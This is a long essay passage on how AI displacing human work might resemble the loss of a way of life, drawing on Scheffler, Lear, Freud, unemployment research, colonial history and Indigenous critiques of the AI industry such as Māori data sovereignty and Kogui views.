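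Harry Frankfurt thinks Scheffler underrates what people value for its own sake, such as music, friendship and creative work. He argues that a painter may get enormous satisfaction from a marvellous picture even if nobody will be around to see it after doomsday. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, doubts this. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink shortly after his death, and suspects Frankfurt would not bother to write his reply to Scheffler. But the island has no present readers as well as no future ones, and Altshuler concedes that Frankfurt could say he would miss only his contemporaries. Frankfurt does think people need others, living now or later, to be aware of them.

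Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, spends most of his reply on the fear of death and on whether immortal people could value anything. He also suggests a useful variation on one of Scheffler's examples, in which you either die sooner and humanity survives you, or live to old age and humanity dies when you do. Someone who chooses to die sooner can't be doing so just to avoid being the last person on earth. According to an anonymous reader's notes on the reply, *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), he thinks people would sincerely see stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival than their own, but he adds that this concern may ultimately be selfish. Wolf and Frankfurt have a similar doubt, since anyone whose own life would feel empty without future people has a selfish reason to want them.

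All of this relies on guesses about how people would feel. Stone, in *Death and the Afterlife*, objects that nobody has lived in such a world, so intuitions about it deserve little trust. Wolf is more convincing than Scheffler about what people would have reason to do. But people with good reasons to carry on may still lose motivation. Most of the young mathematicians surveyed in 2026 had lost motivation over something far smaller than the end of humanity, so Scheffler's prediction about feelings is not far-fetched.

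### A future that does not need people's help

AI displacement differs from both scenarios because people would go on having children. There would still be readers, audiences and patients. Nobody could benefit from a cure for cancer after the asteroid, whereas with AI, patients might get the cure sooner, though human researchers would have little to do with it.

Scheffler's account of tradition is closer to this situation. He thinks people who belong to a tradition can see themselves as custodians of something valuable that they will hand on, and that valuing a thing normally involves seeing reasons to help preserve it. AI systems might preserve a tradition's texts, teach its music and add to both. The tradition would then be safer, but its members would have less to do to preserve it.

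In a Boston Review review of Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston imagines futures that still contain people. In one, Mafia-like families fight each other across the galaxy. In another, everyone does nothing but take part in reality shows. Johnston finds such futures at least as demoralizing as extinction. In a passage that Lerner quotes, Scheffler concedes something similar, saying it might make a difference if our successors were "thoroughly and irredeemably depraved". If they are right, it is not enough for people to exist in the future; they must also live in a way that people today could see as worthwhile.

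But Johnston also sees a problem here. If a generation's lives can be worthwhile only when later people live worthwhile lives, then the last generation's lives are not worthwhile, because nobody comes after it. The generation before it then fails the same test, and so does every earlier one, back to the first humans. Since humanity will end some day, nobody's life would ever have been worthwhile. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. He avoids this conclusion by arguing that some things must be good whatever comes afterwards, including food, dancing, conversation, raising children and helping someone in distress.

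People displaced by AI could do everything on Johnston's list, so their lives could be full of value by his standard. His argument works well against the claim that all value depends on the future, but it does not show that displaced people would feel their lives had value, because people can be demoralized for bad reasons.

Scheffler is less comforting about games. He thinks people enjoy Monopoly partly because it is a relief to spend an evening on something that doesn't really matter. If little else in their lives mattered either, the relief might disappear. Or people might cling to games as a substitute, much as James's characters cling to dolls. Either outcome would be a problem for Suits's utopia of games. The popularity of chess and Go does not remove the problem, because most players still have jobs to take a break from.

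Regret can also be reasonable when nobody ends up worse off. Timmerman argues this in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* with a story about a family who study art for years to prepare for a visit to the Louvre, which burns down the night before they get there. They go cycling and see palaces instead, and have a better time than they would have had at the museum. They still have reason to be sorry, because they had built part of their lives around seeing those paintings. As with Lederman's grief for the dialects, their regret doesn't show that things turned out worse.

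Altshuler's point about Scheffler's comparison may matter more for AI. People can live with knowing they will die because they have always known it, and they choose projects that suit a mortal life. A fair comparison would involve immortals who suddenly learned they would die, and their projects might collapse too. Present-day ambitions similarly suit a world in which only humans can do most things, and people who grow up with capable AI may choose ambitions that suit theirs. Scheffler considers a version of this reply and doubts it would help the last generation of humans, who he thinks would lack confidence from the start. The suicides among young Greenlanders also suggest that people who grow up after a loss may not adapt to it.

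### Lear on mourning

Lear wrote about the end of humanity in *Imagining the End* (2022), a book from the time of the coronavirus pandemic. Its chapter "We Will Not Be Missed!" is about a young academic's remark at a conference on climate catastrophe. The remark implied that the planet would be better off without us. An essay in The New York Review of Books on Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* describes two writers who defend this idea at length. Patricia MacCormack wants people to stop reproducing for the sake of other species. David Benatar wants them to stop because he thinks human lives contain far more pain than pleasure.

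Lear hears the remark as a way to avoid grief, since someone who decides that humanity was worthless has nothing to be sad about. He thinks it leaves out the greatness people have been capable of. He draws on Freud's essay "On Transience", written during the First World War. Freud describes a summer walk with a young poet who could not enjoy the countryside because its beauty was bound to fade. Freud thought the poet was recoiling from the pain of mourning. For Freud and Lear, healthy mourning hurts but eventually ends by itself, and the mourner can then love new things while keeping the old ones in memory. The war had shattered Freud's own belief in the progress of civilization, but he ended the essay hoping that people would rebuild what the war had destroyed, perhaps on firmer ground.

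Freud's essay also contains an answer to Scheffler. Freud accepted that later generations might not understand our poets, and that all life on earth might end. But he thought beauty did not need to outlast us, because its value lies in what it means to us while we are alive.

In one sense the young academic was right. If humans died out, nobody would be left to miss them in the way Lear cares about. Elephants may grieve for other elephants, but they won't remember Bach or the slave trade, or work out which parts of human history were admirable. Lear thinks the humanities do this. They mourn what was best in the past by offering it as an example people can follow in new ways, not as a museum piece. The end of humanity would therefore destroy many good things and, as far as anyone knows, the only creatures able to recognize that they had been good.

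AI displacement would be a much smaller loss than one that left no one to mourn, because billions of people would survive it. But to mourn, they would have to understand what had been lost, and the grandchildren of a displaced translator might not. They would also need something new to care about. Freud hoped to rebuild a civilization, and the Crow took up farming. People who turn to a new kind of work might find that AI already does that too, and have to start mourning again.

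### What an outside culture did, and whether AI could do it

In the colonial cases, the outside culture oppressed the people who were losing their way of life. It also gave them a standard of comparison, offered them new roles and recorded what they had. AI might do some of this for humanity, but it is an unusual outsider because it has learned most of what it knows from human writing.

There are reasons to hope that AI would not take over the oppression. AI systems have no settlers looking for farmland, and companies generally train them to be polite. But Fanon's well-meaning doctors still did harm, and AI systems could outbid people for land and energy without ill will, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. AI systems also learn from a great deal of writing by colonizers about the supposed inferiority of the people they ruled. Companies try to train such attitudes out, but they can't be certain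 that none remain.

Comparing themselves with an outside culture did people the harm that Fanon described, but it also helped reveal problems. Greenland's suicide rate looks even more alarming beside Denmark's, and Sōseki could say what was wrong with Japan's development partly because he could compare it with another country's. AI could help people compare their lives with their own past instead, by describing in detail how earlier generations spent their days and what they were proud of. People might then notice that something had gone missing.

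People from the past can't reply, however. A Danish visitor to Nuuk might notice a problem that everyone there took for granted, whereas an AI system trained mostly on what people write may take the same things for granted. People would also be asking the systems that had displaced them whether the displacement was going well, and even an honest answer might be hard to trust.

New roles were probably the most useful thing an outside culture offered. AI could be an excellent teacher and might invent new occupations. But a Crow lawyer was useful to other Crow, who needed someone to argue for them in Washington. If AI systems were better lawyers, a role they invented to keep people busy would be more like a game.

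Lear's view that people learn how to live from particular individuals suggests another difficulty. One of his examples is a schoolteacher he still remembers for quietly telling him not to swear in the playground. An AI system can describe a good life for people without work, but it can't set an example by living one, because it doesn't grow old or bring up children. People would have to learn from others who had lived well without work. Such people may well appear, and AI could at least help others hear about them.

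AI is best suited to keeping records. Frank Linderman could interview only a few old Crow, using interpreters and sign language. AI systems could record the last speakers of every dialect in Val Camonica, transcribe the interviews and answer a grandchild's questions about them. Enthusiasts revived Cornish from a much smaller record. Lear hopes people will use the humanities as a source of things to take up again, and they could use such an archive the same way.

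But Linderman was a particular listener, not just a store of information, and Plenty Coups decided what to tell him. The chief signed the finished account with his thumbprint so that both peoples would know the words were his. His silence about the reservation years became the subject of Lear's book. An AI system that had collected everything the Crow ever wrote might have filled that gap with a plausible story, and it would have missed whatever nobody had thought to write down.

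It is less clear whether being remembered by AI would comfort people. Scheffler thinks people want others to remember them because this gives them a place in the future, which then seems "more like a party one had to leave early". He briefly considers a new species of nonhuman persons replacing humanity, and thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but not as good as human survival. AI trained on human writing is much more closely connected to our history than an unrelated species would be. But this kind of comfort requires someone to do the remembering, and nobody knows whether an AI system experiences anything when it retrieves a memory. If AI displaced humans, their descendants could still remember them, using AI to store and find the records.

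Humanity might also keep an outside culture of its own. Several hundred thousand Amish people in North America limit their use of modern technology, with each community deciding which devices to allow. Communities that kept AI out could show everyone else what life without it was like and take in people who wanted to leave. They would need enough land and legal protection to survive beside a far more productive economy. Securing these would be difficult but possible, and probably easier before AI displacement than after it.

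### Losing work when others lose it too

A shared loss could be easier to bear because nobody need feel singled out. Andrew Clark tested this idea in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), using seven annual waves of a British survey that interviewed the same people each year in the 1990s. The survey measured mental well-being with twelve questions about things like sleep, strain and self-confidence. Unemployed people felt worse than people with jobs, but the gap was smaller when their partner was out of work, or when more people in their household or region were. The pattern remained when Clark controlled for lasting differences between individuals, so it doesn't only reflect more resilient people living in regions with few jobs.

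The effect of regional unemployment was clearest among men. By Clark's estimates, the gap between unemployed and employed men would close completely only if more than 20 per cent of the region's workforce was unemployed. Most of Britain had much lower rates at the time, so this estimate extrapolates beyond most of the data. Clark explains the effect by treating employment as a social norm, which hurts less to break when many others are breaking it too. When jobs are scarce, unemployed people may also blame themselves less or have more company during the day.

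The German economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied what happens when the norm no longer applies to a person. Their paper *Changing Identity* (2014) followed long-term unemployed people into retirement, using a long-running German survey in which people rate their life satisfaction every year from 0 to 10. These people had no job before or after retiring, so their days changed much less than those of people who had just left work. Yet their satisfaction rose by a few tenths of a point on average. That is less than people typically lose when they become unemployed, but it is a lot for a change of label from "unemployed" to "retired". The satisfaction of people who retired from a job hardly changed.

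After accounting for income and other circumstances, Hetschko and colleagues attribute the improvement to identity. Society expects an unemployed person of 60 to look for work, but not a pensioner of 65. Part of the improvement may have practical causes, because pensioners no longer have to send off hopeless applications or report to a job centre, and a pension is secure. But those burdens exist because others think the unemployed ought to be working, so losing work without stigma would also mean being free of them.

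Together, the two studies suggest that much of the misery of unemployment comes from other people seeing it as a personal failure. If AI made most people's work unnecessary and nobody blamed them for it, this part of the misery could shrink. That is a reason for optimism, and writers who predict mass despair from data on today's unemployed should take it into account.

But both studies come from societies in which most working-age adults had jobs. Retirement is respectable partly because pensioners have already worked and younger people still do. A 20-year-old whom nobody will ever need has no working past. The people in Clark's survey could also hope to find work again. And both studies measured distress or satisfaction, not loss of meaning.

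An older study examined something closer to a loss shared by a whole community. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and a team of researchers studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. In about three-quarters of its 478 families, nobody had a job. Although people had more free time and the village library had stopped charging for loans, borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Men walked slowly down the main street and lost track of the hours. Women, who still had households to run, walked faster. The villagers were very poor, which may explain much of their apathy. Still, the men had nothing to do even though being unemployed was normal in Marienthal.

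Clark also found that people whose well-being fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to still be unemployed later, apparently because some of them were unhappy enough to look harder for work. If a loss hurts less when everyone shares it, people may also do less to reverse it. That would be harmless if the new life was good, but they might also settle into a bad one, with no neighbouring society to compare it with.

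## The AI industry and its Indigenous critics

Losing one's work seems to hurt less when many other people lose theirs too and nobody is to blame. Critics of the AI industry, many of them Indigenous, doubt that its harms will be shared in that way. They argue that AI companies already take what belongs to other people, ignore or belittle them, and use up their land and water. If they are right, AI displacement may share the features that were supposed to make colonization harsher.

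### Is taking data like taking land?

In the late nineteenth century the British South Africa Company, led by Cecil Rhodes, ran telegraph wires into Matabeleland, in what is now Zimbabwe. Advisers to Lobengula, the Ndebele king, suspected that the white men meant to tie him up with the wires. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two scholars of communication, retell the story in *Colonialismo de datos* (2026). The advisers had misunderstood the wires but were right to be suspicious. The company went to war with the Ndebele in 1893, partly on the pretext that local people were stealing the copper wire, and the telegraph helped it coordinate its troops. By 1930 Europeans made up 5 per cent of the country's population and held about half its land.

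Couldry and Mejias think people have similar reasons to distrust the companies that collect their data. They have been developing the idea of "data colonialism" for almost a decade, and in 2026 Pope Leo XIV used the word "colonialism" for the AI industry's power. Their December essay, *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (2026), reduces colonialism to two principles: an elite seizes assets all over the world, and it adopts a way of thinking that justifies the seizure. They find both in AI. Companies treat almost everything that writers, artists and musicians have made as free material for training, and their data centres consume land and natural resources.

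The AI industry most resembles colonizers in how it justifies itself. Colonizers often claimed that the land they wanted was empty or that nobody was really using it. Couldry and Mejias (2024) point out in *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities* that the industry talks about people's lives as if they were "just there" for it to process.

Consent also works in a partly similar way. Spanish conquerors read Indigenous people the *Requerimiento*, a text in a language they did not know, which told them to accept Spanish rule or face dispossession and slavery. Couldry and Mejias compare it to the terms and conditions people accept with a click. The comparison is imperfect because nobody enslaves a person who declines, but people who click do not know what they are agreeing to either. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) add that one person who deletes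 an app changes very little. Individual speakers of a dying dialect could likewise do little to save it.

The comparison with colonial land seizure fails in one important respect. A novelist still has her novel after a company copies it, whereas the Crow lost their hunting grounds completely. Couldry concedes in *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023) that he does not mean "a literal grab of land".

People can still lose control and income. Tufan Chakma, who draws the struggles of Indigenous communities in Bangladesh, told Sangma in *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples’ Realities* that people had used his work without permission "too many times" and that copied digital art sells well on T-shirts. He still has every drawing, but the copies may take his customers. Those copyists were human, but an AI system that produces pictures in his style on request could do the same thing faster.

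Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, suggests a better comparison for some of the harm. She argues that recording data about people is more like rebuilding a seafaring community's town without piers than like stealing its land. The sea is still there, but the town has no place for what people used to do with it. She is thinking of databases that sort people into categories that don't fit them. The comparison also fits Lear's account of counting coups on the reservation.

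The historian Quinn Slobodian raises a more basic objection in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. He argues that people under colonial rule could hardly fail to notice it, whereas most users have to be told that companies are harvesting their data. Users also get real pleasure and convenience in return. And more than half of Americans own part of the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds, so he would call such users "digital creoles", who suffer from the system and profit from it. He thinks ordinary capitalism explains most of this. Couldry and Mejias reply that they agree about capitalism and are tracing how colonialism led to its present stage.

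Slobodian is probably right about the word "colonialism". Seizure plus a justification would also describe English landlords fencing off common land, which few people call colonialism. But his points about pleasure and share ownership mostly concern users in rich countries, as he acknowledges. Pleasure also doesn't show that the terms were fair, since the Yir Yoront enjoyed the missionaries' tobacco. By Ypi's standard, the question about AI is who sets the terms, whether or not anything has been taken.

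### What Indigenous critics want

Nina Sangma, who is Garo and works for the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, calls Big Tech "colonization in fancy code" in her essay for Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organization. She worries most about what governments will do with the technology. The authorities in Manipur, in north-eastern India, have begun to use facial recognition and drones against unrest. She recalls the killing of 17 Indigenous people in the mining state of Chhattisgarh in 2012, and of nine Indigenous leaders in the Philippines in 2020 after protests against dams. Although AI did not cause those deaths, governments with such a record now have better tools for finding people they consider suspicious, so nobody should assume that AI will spread without violence.

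Sangma also says that "missing data means missing people", because AI systems serve people badly when those people hardly appear in the training data. This seems to clash with her complaint about stolen art, since the companies apparently take too much from Indigenous people while also including too little of them. Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism* quotes critics who make both complaints. Brian Ritchie, a member of the Chapleau Cree First Nation who founded an AI company, says he has never seen Indigenous people involved in training AI. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher, points out that communities deliberately keep some knowledge private. He adds that consulting them takes time, which American companies racing Chinese ones do not want to spend.

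The two complaints are compatible if the issue is who decides what goes into AI systems. A community might want a translation system to include its language but not its ceremonies.

Others reject AI entirely. King wrote *AI is Anti-Indigenous* (2026) for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, which returns land in the San Francisco Bay Area to Indigenous people. She tells readers to delete their ChatGPT accounts and stop using generative AI immediately. She grants that AI might do wonderful things but believes that a technology made for profit never will. She also argues that "AI colonialism" has spread beyond Indigenous people and is about to swallow the entire working class, so she treats colonial and universal harm as stages of the same harm.

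Her paper is a polemic, and parts of it are unconvincing. She calls AI a cheap categorizing machine that doesn't work as advertised. If that were true, workers would have little to fear from it, and it would have had less effect on mathematics this past year.

The spiritual authorities of the Kogui, who live in the Sierra Nevada de Santa Marta in Colombia, take a very different tone. *An Urgent Message on Artificial Intelligence from the Kogui People* (Moscote Alberto and Mamatacán Sauna, 2026), which reached a wide audience that October, says "We do not come in opposition". They compare AI to a mirror that greatly magnifies what it reflects. In their view, people who ask how to align AI with human values overlook the fact that human beings are the only example it has. They want to know which values are going into it and who is choosing them. According to Quintero's (2026) summary in *Un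 mensaje desde el corazón del mundo sobre la inteligencia artificial*, they also remind readers that AI has a body of minerals, water, energy and land, and they fear "an unconscious people holding great power" more than a conscious machine.

The Kogui authorities disagree with critics who want better data. Their knowledge passes from an old man to a young one through years of practice on a mountain with no ambulance or hospital nearby. A machine can store a recording of the elder's voice, they say, but the rest "is not in a form that can be gathered". They don't expect outsiders to take this on trust. They consult one another to test what a spiritual leader perceives, and they reject the result if it produces division or personal gain.

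This matters for the claim that nobody would be left outside a humanity displaced by AI. If the Kogui are right, AI could do all the work in Bogotá and still not do what a young Kogui man learns to do. They may already be the kind of outside culture that humanity would need, with a far longer record than any community founded for the purpose. But they could be that only as long as they keep their mountain. They also know how outsiders see them, and they write "You are the one holding the gun" in reply to anyone who wants to call them savages.

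### Māori speech technology

In the Stanford Humanities Center's *AI*, the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga passes on a colleague's question about whether AI is a revolution for Indigenous peoples or their new colonizer. Whaanga worries that AI will speed up the loss of languages, and with them identity and power. But he thinks one essay can't settle the question, and he wants Indigenous peoples to help shape AI so that it serves their languages and knowledge.

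For generations, schools in New Zealand punished Māori children for speaking their language. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the country's far north, asked people to read Māori sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 of them recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Its engineers used the recordings to build a system that transcribes Māori with about 92 per cent accuracy. When an American company offered to buy such recordings, Te Hiku refused. It licenses the data only for uses that benefit Māori.

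In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on audio from the internet. OpenAI listed nearly 1,400 hours of Māori among the training material, though software had sorted the languages and may have mislabelled some of it. Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked Māori for permission. It had lost some of its power to decide who could build Māori speech technology and on what terms, although no recording had disappeared and a free system that understands some Māori is useful to Māori speakers. Couldry and Mejias's argument depends on a loss of about this kind, which is real but much smaller than the loss of a hunting ground.

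The example is still encouraging because Māori speakers did not have to choose between rejecting AI and accepting whatever a company offered. But a community that owns its recordings can still depend on others for nearly everything else. Te Hiku, for example, has to rely on the American company Nvidia for the chips it uses to train its models.

### Land, water and minerals

Some disputes concern actual land. In January 2025 the chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation in Alberta wrote an open letter opposing a huge AI data centre that investors planned for the nation's traditional territory, complaining that nobody had properly consulted his people. The same year, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation went to court over a data centre planned beside its reservation in western New York. King quotes Krystal Two Bulls, an Oglala Lakota and Northern Cheyenne activist who calls such projects modern-day settler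 colonialism.

Data centres' use of water has also caused conflict. In 2020 Google got a permit for a data centre in Santiago, Chile, that would have drawn up to 169 litres a second from an aquifer during a long drought. Residents protested, and in 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit. Google then said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Lobengula had no comparable court that could restrain Rhodes.

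Mining minerals does more harm. Arun mentions children who risk their lives to mine cobalt in the Congo because their families have no other way to live. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, so AI is responsible for only a small part of this harm.

These cases show that the growth of AI involves some dispossession, and that it tends to hit people whom earlier colonizers had already left with little land or power. The scale is still far smaller than in Zimbabwe, where colonizers took half the land. A large data centre may cover a few square kilometres, and its neighbours usually keep their homes. That could change if AI systems ever outbid people everywhere for land and energy, in which case the Sturgeon Lake Cree will have been early victims of a general dispossession.

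### An experiment with writing suggestions

Contempt and cultural pressure are harder to observe than a building site. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested whether AI pushes people towards Western ways of writing. The participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived their whole lives in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

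The researchers randomly assigned some participants to write with AI. Whenever these participants paused, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested up to ten words, which they could accept with one key or ignore. Although nobody had told the model to be American, the first food it suggested to the Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was Christmas.

AI supplied about 53 per cent of the text in the Indians' essays and 42 per cent in the Americans'. It saved both groups roughly a third of their time and made their essays more alike. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity between an Indian essay and an American one on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Agarwal and colleagues also compared AI-assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. AI shifted the Indians' writing towards the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard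 deviations and the Americans' writing towards the Indians' by 0.12, both of which are small shifts.

The researchers also trained a simple program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right 91 per cent of the time when people wrote without AI and 84 per cent when they wrote with it. For the emails to the boss, which contain few obvious clues such as the name of a dish, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 per cent, not far above chance, so AI had changed more than the obvious cultural references. One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without AI, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, who had help from AI, described the festival in words that could equally apply to Thanksgiving, as a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

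The results are less certain than the statistics suggest. The similarity test treats nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as separate observations, although only 118 people wrote them. What people chose to write about hardly changed. Five of the 36 Indians with AI picked Christmas, compared with three of the 24 without. The experiment also ended with the essays, so it can't show whether anyone went on to write or think differently. In 2026 Aditya Vashistha, one of the researchers, told Axios that AI models still often describe all Indian food as rich, aromatic and spicy, though some of it isn't. This was an expert's observation, not a repeat of the experiment, and newer models may give better suggestions.

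The Indians could reject any of the AI's suggestions, and they accepted a larger share than the Americans did, so it would be a stretch to call this contempt. It is more like what happened on Ocracoke, where islanders lost their dialect among outsiders they liked. AI also made the Americans' essays more alike, so both groups lost some variety, but the Indians moved further towards someone else's way of writing.

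Research on dialect offers better evidence of contempt. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard American English. In imaginary murder trials, the models also sentenced them to death more often. The researchers had given the models only a few sentences in each dialect and no information about race. People judged this way could suffer much of the harm Fanon described even if no human meant to harm them. Sangma reports contempt from people as well. She says that the few Indigenous participants at meetings on AI policy often leave feeling patted on the head.

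### Who would lose first and who would own the systems

Someone could accept all these complaints and still think they have little to do with AI displacement. Companies copied the recordings, and governments flew the drones. Both could stop, and AI could still take over everyone's work, including that of the executives and officials. A government can also use AI to spy on villagers who all keep their jobs. On this view, the critics describe familiar wrongs that people commit with a new tool, whereas AI displacement would happen to people in general.

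The distinction is sound, and it limits what the Indigenous cases can prove. Surveillance in Manipur is not evidence of how people feel when nobody needs their work. But the same companies and governments would carry out much of the displacement and decide what everyone else got in return. How they treat people with little power now is some evidence of how they would treat the much larger number whom AI would leave in that position.

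The first people to lose work to AI may include those who helped to build it. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, who label the material from which AI learns. Posada argues that the industry depends on existing inequality between countries. Arun notes that poorly paid Kenyans labelled data to make ChatGPT less violent and racist, although the model is unlikely to be proficient in their local languages. AI systems can now do a growing part of this labelling. If they take over the rest, the workers will lose their wages and have no claim on what their work produced.

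Their governments might not be able to compensate them. The United States could in principle tax its AI companies and pay every American an income, but Venezuela and Kenya can tax only what those companies earn within their jurisdictions. Common Dreams' *Oligarchical AI Neocolonialism* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that countries whose banks, courts and hospitals run on foreign systems will become "permanent digital tenants". That may be too gloomy, because free models could let these countries run their own systems, and competition could keep the price of foreign ones low. But people who propose sharing the wealth from AI usually don't specify which people would receive it.

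Even in the United States, ownership is less widely shared than Slobodian's figure suggests. More than half of Americans own some shares, but the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of the value. Slobodian himself mentions that some technology companies have special classes of shares, which make it hard for other shareholders to change how the companies are run. People with a small holding in a pension fund get a little of the profit and have almost no influence over these decisions.

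If AI ended up doing nearly all the work, a founder in California and a former call-centre worker in Manila would both live in a world that no longer needed their labour. That loss would be universal, but only the worker would be dispossessed. The founder would still own the machines and could tell them what to do, while the worker might depend on a foreign company's charity.

Several other differences from colonization would then shrink too. The owners would be a group of humans who escaped much of the loss. They might offer everyone else new roles or a generous income, or they might come to despise people who live at their expense, as the Meiji government despised the samurai. Clark found that unemployed people take comfort in a shared loss, but that comfort would weaken if one visible group had kept its power. Young people in Manila could grow up seeing Californians as the people who matter,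 much as a young man in Nuuk in 1975 could see the Danes.

The owners might not stay in charge forever. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, competition would push the owners to hand over more and more decisions to AI, until they owned the companies without really running them. Everyone would then share the loss, but perhaps only after one or more generations in which some people did not. In the meantime, the others would have little to do and would also be under someone else's control.

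Slobodian notes that worried leaders of AI companies have begun to propose social safety nets and public wealth funds. He thinks they do so because they know that losing public support would limit their power. The British South Africa Company did not need the support of the Ndebele, and its shareholders lived in another country. AI companies still depend on voters, customers and employees in many countries, who can ask for a share of ownership as well as an income. These groups will find it harder to insist on either once the companies no longer need them.
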